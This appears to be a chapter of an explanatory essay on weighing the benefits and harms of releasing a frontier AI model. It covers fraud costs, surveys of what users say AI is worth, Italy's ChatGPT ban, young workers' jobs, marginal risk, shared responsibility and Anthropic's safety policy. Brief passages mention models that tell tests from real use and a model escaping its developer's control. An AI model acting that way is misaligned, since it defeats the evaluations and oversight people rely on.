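|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14 | $4 | $10 |
| Some | $14 | $7 | $7 |
| As many as at home | $14 | $14 | $0 |

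In the last row, everyone in both countries has lost $10 because of the release and the estimate is zero.

A worldwide launch leaves no unaffected country to use as a comparison. Rival launches also make it hard to compare outcomes before and after a release. Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. If fraud had jumped in August, a before-and-after comparison could not have separated the two models' effects, let alone divided responsibility between the developers.

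A developer can create a comparison group by admitting users in random order, and a staged launch provides some of the same information. Such comparisons work well for measuring benefits to users but badly for measuring fraud, because someone still waiting for access gets the same scam calls as everyone else.

Small effects also require large samples. Most people lose nothing to fraud in a given year and a few lose thousands of dollars, so individual losses vary widely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs about

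*n* = 15.7 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

people in each group, where *s* is the standard deviation of individual losses. If *s* is $1,000 and *d* is $10, each group needs about 157,000 people. Even that many would not help with events that hit a whole country at once, such as a new banking rule.

### What users say AI is worth to them

Benefits to users are easier to measure because researchers can ask them. In a choice experiment, researchers offer people money to give up a product and vary the amount at random. The share who refuse each offer shows how much people value the product. Someone who gives up a paid product also stops paying for it, so the least she would accept estimates her consumer surplus, the value she gets beyond the price.

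The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their estimate that Americans gained $97 billion in 2024, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion in US revenue from these tools. Slides by Collis show how users responded to each offer and give the calculation as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months.

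| Offer for one month without generative AI | Share who would take the money |
|---|---|
| $1 | 44.1% |
| $3 | 49.4% |
| $7 | 53.5% |
| $20 | 57.9% |
| $55 | 71.6% |
| $150 | 72.5% |
| $400 | 87.8% |

Plotting the share of users who refuse against the size of the offer gives a curve, and the average value is the area under it. If we join the points with straight lines and assume that nobody would give up the tools for nothing, the average is about $98, though about half of all users would have accepted $3. More than three-quarters of that average comes from the part of the curve above $55, so the $97 billion depends mostly on the 28% of users who turned down $55.

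Two newer surveys found higher values. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) compares about 1,500 users in July 2025 with about 1,900 in March 2026. The average value per user rose from $98 to $124.50 a month, and the median from $3.39 to $11.48. Together with growth in the number of users, this raised the yearly total from $116 billion to $172 billion. Nguyen's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The average fell slightly after March, so the latest growth came from new users.

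These totals could be too low, because 12% of people in the March survey refused the highest offer of $500 and the calculation counts nothing above that. They could also be too high, because people may say they would refuse money that they would take if someone really offered it.

For a release decision, the main difficulty is that the question covers all AI tools at once. The average user values the whole technology at $124.50 a month, or $1,494 a year, but a user who lost only one model could switch to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no systematic difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one. The $300 in the example release is about a fifth of the yearly average, which may still be too high for a single model with close substitutes.

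Survey estimates of how much people use AI at work can depend on the question. Users in the March survey said on average that the tools supported about 20% of their work. Other researchers asked how long people use the tools each day and estimated between 1% and 7% of work hours. A lawyer who uses a chatbot for two minutes before spending the afternoon writing a memo could truthfully report either two minutes of use or a whole afternoon of work supported by AI.

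To report how much time an AI tool saved her, a lawyer has to imagine the same week without it, and she may not know that a colleague spent an hour correcting what it wrote. Even an accurate estimate can miss the effects on other people. If AI halves the time every scientist needs for a grant application, each of them can accurately report saving days of work. But if they all use those days to apply for more grants, the funder still has the same budget and its reviewers have twice as much to read.

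### Products that their own users would abolish

A person may pay for a product mainly because being without it is unpleasant once everyone else has it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this for TikTok and Instagram in experiments where college students had real money at stake.

The standard measure of a social media account's value is how much a student would need to be paid to give it up while her friends keep theirs. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that someone who is inactive on social media can end up socially excluded. Part of the payment therefore compensates the student for exclusion that the platform itself created. Finding out whether the platform makes her better off requires comparing her life now with a life in which nobody uses it.

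Bursztyn and colleagues used students' answers to estimate the value of social media platforms. They found a gain on the standard measure of consumer welfare, but a loss once they counted the harm to non-users. They also report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist, which they call a product market trap.

With invented numbers, a student's position might look like this.

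| Situation | Her welfare, compared with no platform |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the platform | $0 |
| Everyone else uses it and she does not | −$60 a month |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$20 a month |

Suppose a student would want $40 a month to leave a platform by herself, but would pay $20 a month for the platform to disappear. If a thousand students are in her position, an ordinary choice experiment would record a benefit of $40,000 a month, even though the platform does $20,000 of harm a month.

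The same could happen with AI. Suppose the users in the example release compete with one another for jobs and clients, and that being without the model once the others have it would cost each of them $350 a year. Each user would still pay up to $300 for access, but would be $50 worse off than if the developer had kept the model internal. The users' $30 billion gain would become a $5 billion loss, and the release as a whole would go from a net gain of $9 billion to a net loss of $26 billion.

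Most AI use probably doesn't work this way. In the March survey, 84% of users said they looked for information with AI, and a person who finds a good recipe doesn't make others worse off. Writing, which 54% mentioned, is more likely to fit the pattern, since it includes job applications and sales pitches, where people compete. The experiments covered only two social media platforms and one kind of user, so they don't provide a figure for AI. But researchers could ask office workers how much they would need to be paid to give up AI tools if no one else did, and then how much if all their competitors gave them up too.

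Effects on non-users can also be good. A patient benefits if her doctor uses AI to catch a mistake, and a survey of what the doctor would pay for the tool may leave out most of that benefit.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month. This gave economists a comparison they normally lack, between a large group of people who lost access suddenly, for reasons unrelated to their work, and similar people elsewhere in Europe who kept it.

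Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared hourly records of code posted to GitHub, a software-sharing site, by more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. In the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% relative to the others, then recovered. That loss equals one working day, or about 5% of a month's work.

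The recovery does not show that programmers could manage without ChatGPT, because many of the Italians in the data may have been using it again by the second week. Searches for tools that get around censorship rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Some later analyses of the ban find a loss of several percent, while others find no systematic change among experienced programmers.

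WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a study that used share prices instead. Researchers in St. Louis and Singapore compared the stock market values of Italian firms in different industries during the ban, and concluded that it had hurt both productivity and investors' behaviour. Share prices react quickly, which suits such a short event. But they reflect investors' expected profits, so a firm that gains by taking a rival's customers looks the same as one that gains by making a better product. Investors may also have valued Italian firms lower because they expected more bans.

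These studies measured what people lose when they can no longer use a tool they already rely on. A programmer who has arranged her week around ChatGPT may lose more in her first two days without it than she gained from it in any earlier two days. Over several years without it, she might find other ways to work. A month is too short to tell whether she would, or whether relying on the chatbot had made her worse at programming.

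Even if the ban is informative about users' benefits, it can be nearly useless for measuring harm to non-users. It stopped people in Italy from opening ChatGPT, but a fraudster in another country could still use it to write to a pensioner in Milan. If fraud against Italians stayed the same that April, this would not have been evidence that the chatbot had no effect on fraud.

### Young workers and missing office jobs

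Payrolls give an exact count of jobs, but economists still disagree about what to compare those counts with. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in data ending in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The declines came mostly from firms hiring fewer young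 people rather than dismissing more, and were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as facts about employment, not as estimates of AI's effect, and find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

A 19% gap can overstate the share of jobs lost, because the gap also grows when people move from exposed occupations to others. Suppose 100 young people work in each group, and AI leads ten to move out of the exposed group and into the other. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. As in the fraud example, the release has affected the comparison group, but here that makes the estimate too high. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

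Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that AI is probably not the main cause of the decline. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their arguments can be checked against public facts. Nearly half the early decline among the software engineers and customer service workers in the original study had occurred by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for companies. Advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates.

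They also show how a narrow age band can mislead. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups keep their size because younger workers age into them. A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages therefore looks as if it targets young workers.

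Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their August revision, young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations diverged by 17.9 percentage points, or 17.8 after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The adjustment relies on pre-2020 data that mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Stronger evidence for their view is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They also address the age band, finding a similar pattern in jobs that do not require a degree, where young people's hiring differs less between exposed and unexposed work.

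Education is harder to deal with. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, from about 18 points to 9. The drop could mean that something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

The choice of data matters even more. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the whole economy, and this evidence supports their warning. Prospects have clearly worsened for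 young people entering exposed office jobs, and AI is a plausible contributor, but it could explain anywhere from most of the gap to very little of it.

Studies that use other measures disagree as well. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, finds 6.7% slower real wage growth in highly exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. That is almost the reverse of the ADP results, where employment diverged and base pay hardly did. *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (North Dallas Gazette, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland analysis of 155 million US job advertisements, which found no link between AI adoption and falling demand for workers. Advertisements are a doubtful measure of demand because AI makes them easy to write, and employers may post more jobs that they have little intention of filling.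 The same doubt applies to the more recent advertisements that Iscenko and Curto Millet count, but not to the peak in early 2022.

Researchers can instead compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not. Iscenko and Curto Millet recount that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no change in job creation at Danish workplaces that adopted AI, and concluded that AI had not caused a decline in early-career employment in Denmark. But firms choose whether to adopt AI. If thriving firms adopt first, their growth can hide jobs that AI has replaced. If adopters take business from firms without AI, some of the lost jobs will be in the comparison group.

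A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued along its path from 2005 to 2019, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The report measures the shortfall against this past trend and uses no comparison group. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report names AI as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. However, its subtitle, as given on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, states as fact that AI "is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

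The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs depends on the projected trend. The projection is 33.4 million jobs and the actual number is 31.9 million, so overestimating annual growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point over seven years would account for the entire shortfall. More recent data, though only for one month, also show rising demand in two of the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that October openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services.

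None of this research can isolate the effect of one release. Even if AI had caused the entire 19% gap, it would have done so over three and a half years in which many companies released many models. To add a row for work to the example release's table, an analyst would need to know what share of the effect is due to this model and what the people affected do instead. A graduate who takes a job paying $10,000 less than the one AI replaced loses about $10,000 a year, not her whole salary, and the savings to the employer who would have hired her count as a benefit.

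### Effects that leave no record

Benefits that people pay for are easy to find because the developer has a list of subscribers, knows how often they use the model, and can survey them. Someone who spends ten minutes a year checking whether messages are genuine is not on that list and has no reason to connect those minutes with a particular model. An analysis that relies on available data will therefore tend to include the users' gains and miss much of the harm to everyone else.

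Even a small omission can change the result. The example release affects two billion people, so a net gain of $9 billion is $4.50 per person, and an unmeasured loss of $4.50 a year each would cancel it. By the formula above, detecting a loss of that size would take about 775,000 people in each group, if there were an unaffected group for comparison.

Benefits lost through delay are also missing from the data. If the developer delays the example model by six months, people go without about $4.5 billion in net gains, assuming the effects are spread evenly over the year. A farmer whose crop fails in those months does not know that the model would have recognised the disease, and no database of AI incidents will list him. Italians noticed when they lost access to ChatGPT in April 2023 because they had already been using it. When a company postpones a launch, nobody has had the product yet, so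 economists have no drop in output to measure.

Which of these errors matters more depends partly on who is deciding. A developer sees its own usage figures and hears from satisfied customers, which makes release look better than it is. A regulator hears from fraud victims and would take the blame for a disaster, but seldom hears from anyone who went without a model for six months, so it has an incentive to wait too long.

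## When other developers would release anyway

The table for the example is based on the assumption that none of the release's effects would occur if the developer kept the model internal. That assumption is wrong if a rival is about to release an equally capable model. Much of the fraud and much of the benefit to users would then occur anyway.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is the risk it poses regardless of what other models exist. Its marginal risk is the risk its release adds to the risk from existing technology and other developers' models. A model that explains how to pick a lock has some absolute risk because a burglar could use it, but its marginal risk is close to zero because the burglar can already learn this from a video.

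Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a way to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models. They defined it as the extent to which these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps. For voice-cloning fraud, an analyst might apply them like this:

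1. Specify the threat. Criminals use the model to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money by phone.
2. Estimate how much criminals already steal this way with other tools.
3. List the existing defences, such as banks that delay large transfers to new accounts.
4. Look for evidence of what the release would add, for instance by testing whether the model fools more people than the best free alternative does.
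5. Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against. A family password works against a perfect imitation as well as a poor one.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how soon a better free tool will appear.

A study that shows only that a model can imitate voices has completed just the first step in assessing marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They judged it low in some cases, such as the use of models to find software flaws, where society had experience with earlier tools. They were judging the models of early 2024, and expected the risk to change as capabilities and defences changed. Two years later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because of its skill at finding software flaws.

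*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the method to AI search, comparing it with ordinary web search, and notes that the six steps lack exact criteria for assessment. Two analysts could follow all six and still disagree about how much added risk is too much.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a release. Models that exceed the best closed ones get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. But the framework warns that a release-day comparison does not show how much harm will follow. Users can later train away a model's safeguards, and some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so test results may mislead. It therefore recommends setting triggers for new comparisons.

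The definition also covers only intentional misuse, so it leaves out harms such as graduates losing their first jobs because of a release. A decision also depends on marginal benefit as well as marginal risk, because a rival's model would replace the benefits of a release as well as its harms.

### A rival three months behind

Suppose a rival will release an equivalent model three months after the example release, whatever the developer does. If the effects are spread evenly over the year, the developer's decision makes a difference only for those three months.

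| Effect | No rival | Equivalent model after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Gains to users | +$30 billion | +$7.5 billion |
| Fraud and checking | −$20 billion | −$5 billion |
| Risk of a disaster | −$1 billion | −$0.25 billion |
| Net gain | +$9 billion | +$2.25 billion |

A developer that discounts three-quarters of the harm because someone else would have caused it must also discount three-quarters of the benefits. The release is still worthwhile, but its net benefit is only a quarter as large. The net loss from a bad release shrinks by the same proportion. If fraud and checking cost $40 billion instead of $20 billion, the release would produce a net loss of $11 billion without the rival and $2.75 billion with it, so it would still be wrong to go ahead.

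Replaceability can change whether a release does net good or net harm only if the rival would replace a larger share of the benefits than of the harms, or the reverse. Suppose the rival's model would be just as useful but have better safeguards, so that it caused fraud at half the rate. If the developer publishes open weights first, criminals can keep using the less protected model all year. Users gain $7.5 billion from having a model three months sooner, but fraud costs $20 billion over the year instead of $7.5 billion. After including $0.25 billion for the disaster, the release does $5.25 billion of net harm.

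In other cases, "someone else would do it" is a good argument. Take the version with $40 billion of fraud, and suppose another company is about to publish a model that criminals can run but most people would find too hard to use. Criminals will do the same damage whether or not the developer releases its own model. The release then adds almost $30 billion of benefits and very little harm, although it would have been a bad decision without the other company's model.

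When a rival would release a model anyway, a developer's own release may add little to some disaster risks but still add to others. A terrorist who needs a capable model can use either one, so the second model adds little danger. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each new model may add its own 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. The disaster row then stays at $1 billion even with the rival, and the net gain falls to $1.5 billion.

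The developer also has to predict what the rival will do. If there is a 60% chance that the rival releases in three months and a 40% chance that it doesn't release at all that year, the expected net gain is $4.95 billion. A harder problem is that the rival may be reacting to the developer. Suppose the rival would release in three months if the developer launches, but in a year if it doesn't. The developer could truthfully say that an equivalent model is coming in three months, but its own launch would be the reason. It should therefore compare its release with a year in which neither model is available.

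### Five developers and one harm

A harm is overdetermined when more than one act would have been enough to cause it. Suppose five developers each release a model that can forge identity documents. Any one of these releases would have forced banks to replace their identity checks at a total cost of $10 billion, and the other four add nothing to that cost.

Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The banks would have paid $10 billion even if any one of the five developers had withheld its model, so each developer's marginal contribution is zero, although together they caused the full loss.

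In 1984, Parfit proposed that the wrong in such cases can lie in what people do together. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here means all five developers. He later dropped the idea, but tiny individual harms cannot explain the wrong here instead, because each release adds no harm at all.

Parfit's proposal explains why the group acted wrongly, but it does not divide the $10 billion in harm among the developers. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives a way to do so. If the developers released one after another, the first would add $10 billion in harm and the rest would add none. Each developer's Shapley value is the average harm it adds over all possible orders. Each comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each is responsible for $2 billion, and the shares add up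 to the total.

Some courts have divided damages by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman with cancer sued makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not show which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court held that, if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the market, each should pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took.

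Suppose the largest of the five AI developers has 40% of the market and the smallest has 5%.

| Method | Largest developer | Smallest developer | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one developer at a time | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Parfit's 1984 view | No separate figure | No separate figure | $10 billion |
| Shapley value | $2 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Market share | $4 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |

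In *Sindell*, only one company had made the pills that the woman's mother took, but there was no evidence of which one. Here, any of the five AI models would have been enough. The makers of DES had also used the same formula, so a company with a tenth of the sales had probably caused about a tenth of the injuries. AI models differ in their safeguards, and criminals may prefer one with few ordinary customers. If they do, dividing damages by market share would make its developer pay far too little.

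Dividing up the total can be a poor guide to a single decision, as with Kagan's five rescuers. Suppose each release also brings $1.5 billion of benefits, and four developers have already released. If the fifth holds back because its Shapley share of the harm is $2 billion, its users lose $1.5 billion and the banks save nothing. The fifth developer should base its decision on its marginal contribution and release.

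But if all five reason this way, they produce $7.5 billion of benefits and $10 billion of harm, so society would have been better off if none had released. The outcome depends on what each expects of the others. A developer that cares about everyone's welfare will hold back if it is sure that the other four will, because releasing alone would do $8.5 billion of net harm. If each of the other four has an independent probability *q* of releasing, the expected harm from one more release is

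(1 − *q*)⁴ × $10 billion

At *q* = 50%, this is $0.625 billion, less than the $1.5 billion of benefits. It exceeds the benefits only when *q* is below about 38%. So even conscientious developers may all release if they distrust one another.

A government can change this by making the developers pay. If each developer would owe $2 billion when all five release, but could earn at most $1.5 billion, none has a financial reason to release. Shapley values and market shares are more useful for setting rules like this, which bind all five, than for advising one developer whose rivals have already decided what to do.

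### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the commitment always had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed this if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

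Version 3.0 dropped the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), released in April, explains why. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, so if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

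Extra requirements apply if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is relatively small. It must then publish:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
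- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. Anthropic kept these rules in version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026. An intermediate version also gave the trust power to request an outside review of any risk report, according to the company's record of changes.

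The requirements apply only if absolute risk is found to be high. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. METR reviewed only the section on AI that speeds up AI research. For that danger, at least, Anthropic did not yet need to argue that its rivals were just as risky.

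Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defends it in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help novices build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that if a company paused alone in this situation, people would mostly think it was raising a false alarm.

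He also says the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. It required a pause if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

Karnofsky denies that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from a mutual agreement to hold back. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. In the five-developer example, this is like knowing that one developer will release no matter what, so the other four cannot reduce the banks' bill by holding back. But many harms, unlike that bill, grow with each additional careless release. If four of five developers add safeguards against fraud, there may well be less fraud even if the fifth does not.

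Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research group GovAI, were rather negative about the new policy at first and became more positive after studying it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. Reporting that the risk is too high while defending deployment would not have the same effect. They also argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

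Defenders of the change argue that the old commitment was unlikely to work. Anthropic could have kept it and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that Anthropic admit its constraints, and they note that it did not weaken any existing safeguards.

This defence is only partly convincing, because the new rules leave the same temptation in place. Anthropic can still justify a dangerous release by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors, and the company admits elsewhere in the policy that it will often lack information about them. The board and the trust will have to rely largely on the company's own comparison. Still, they will have to sign off on it, and outsiders can read at least a redacted version.

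Others objected to the change itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a matter of trust because Anthropic went back on commitments that people had relied on. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's example. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in developers' safety policies, records one company replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, though that alone is not evidence that the company was copying Anthropic.

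### The rising baseline

The ratchet objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the yearly risk of a disaster by no more than a tenth of its current level. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000, it could reach almost 1 in 1,000 after 24 releases, even though every release met the rule. A regulator can avoid this by measuring every model against the technology of a fixed year. Anthropic's policy is a step towards this because it requires the company to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when the company's marginal contribution is small.

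The objection can also apply to a full cost-benefit analysis. Even if each of 24 releases is found to do more good than harm, the 24 together can be harmful overall, because the separate results may not add up to the total effect when each developer leaves out harm that its rivals would have caused anyway. For example, each of the five developers could report a gain of $1.5 billion, for a total of $7.5 billion, in a year when together they made society $2.5 billion worse off.

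A release can also raise the baseline by making rivals hurry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because job candidates and customers reward companies that adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place.

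The usual answer to the ratchet objection is that a developer that holds back alone may achieve nothing. How much it can achieve depends on how far behind its rivals are. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. In the example release, if a rival released an equivalent model after six months, the developer would be responsible for $4.5 billion of the $9 billion net gain. A rival 12 months behind would replace none of the first year's benefits or harms.

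Amodei runs one of the companies he is comparing. Also, the gap between two companies' models in general ability may differ from the gap in a particular danger. A rival that limits its model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, could catch up in usefulness without causing as much harm.

Short gaps between developers also weaken one of Anthropic's remaining promises. It has promised to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for such acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. But if rivals are only a few months behind, Anthropic will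 seldom have clear evidence that none of them is about to catch up.

Even so, Anthropic has recently held back more than its policy's critics might have expected. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, no safety incident prompted the delay, and the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Those fixes are useful whether or not other developers also hold back.

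In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six weeks is short, but it is almost half of a three-month lead. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. A developer that says its rivals would release anyway now has to explain why those rivals would not hold back too.

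## Uncertain and catastrophic outcomes

The example release has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Nobody could estimate the chance so exactly for a real model, but the decision depends on it. With $10 billion to gain and $10 trillion to lose, the release does more good than harm only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000.

### Risk, ambiguity and cluelessness

A casino owner can calculate the probability of every result at the roulette table. A developer can describe an epidemic that its model helps someone start, but has no long record of similar releases from which to work out how likely that is. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each drew this distinction in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, follows Knight in using "risk" when people can assign probabilities to the outcomes and "uncertainty" when they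 cannot. Decision theorists also call such uncertainty "ambiguity".

Ambiguity comes in degrees. A regulator may know that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5% but have no basis for choosing a figure within that range. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and thinks it is much more common than having no idea. The bounds for frontier AI are likely to be wide, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

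Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could be persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number.

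An analyst can also be unsure whether the long-run effects of a choice are good or bad. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are almost always in this position. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. A popular AI model will also affect who is born, and some of those people may do great harm or great good.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, thinks cases like this are unproblematic. We have no more reason to expect a future tyrant if the developer releases the model than if it doesn't, so these possibilities cancel out in expectation and we can decide based on the foreseeable effects. She calls this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons pointing in both directions and no way to weigh them. For example, publishing a model's weights helps outsiders study how to make AI safe, but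 it also helps them build more capable AI. These effects aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

Suppose the long-run effect of the example release could be worth anything from −$50 billion to +$50 billion, and an analyst has no basis for judging one figure more likely than another. If the good and bad possibilities balanced exactly, the $9 billion gain would settle the question. But if she can't say that they balance, she knows only that the total lies between −$41 billion and +$59 billion. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem more widespread than Greaves believes.

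### Averaging over a wide range

Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The expected value depends on the average of these figures, which is about 0.28%, and the highest figure accounts for 90% of that average. The expected loss from the disaster is therefore about $28 billion, which turns the $10 billion gain into a net loss of $18 billion. Using the middle of the range instead, about 1 in 3,200, would give a net gain of almost $7 billion.

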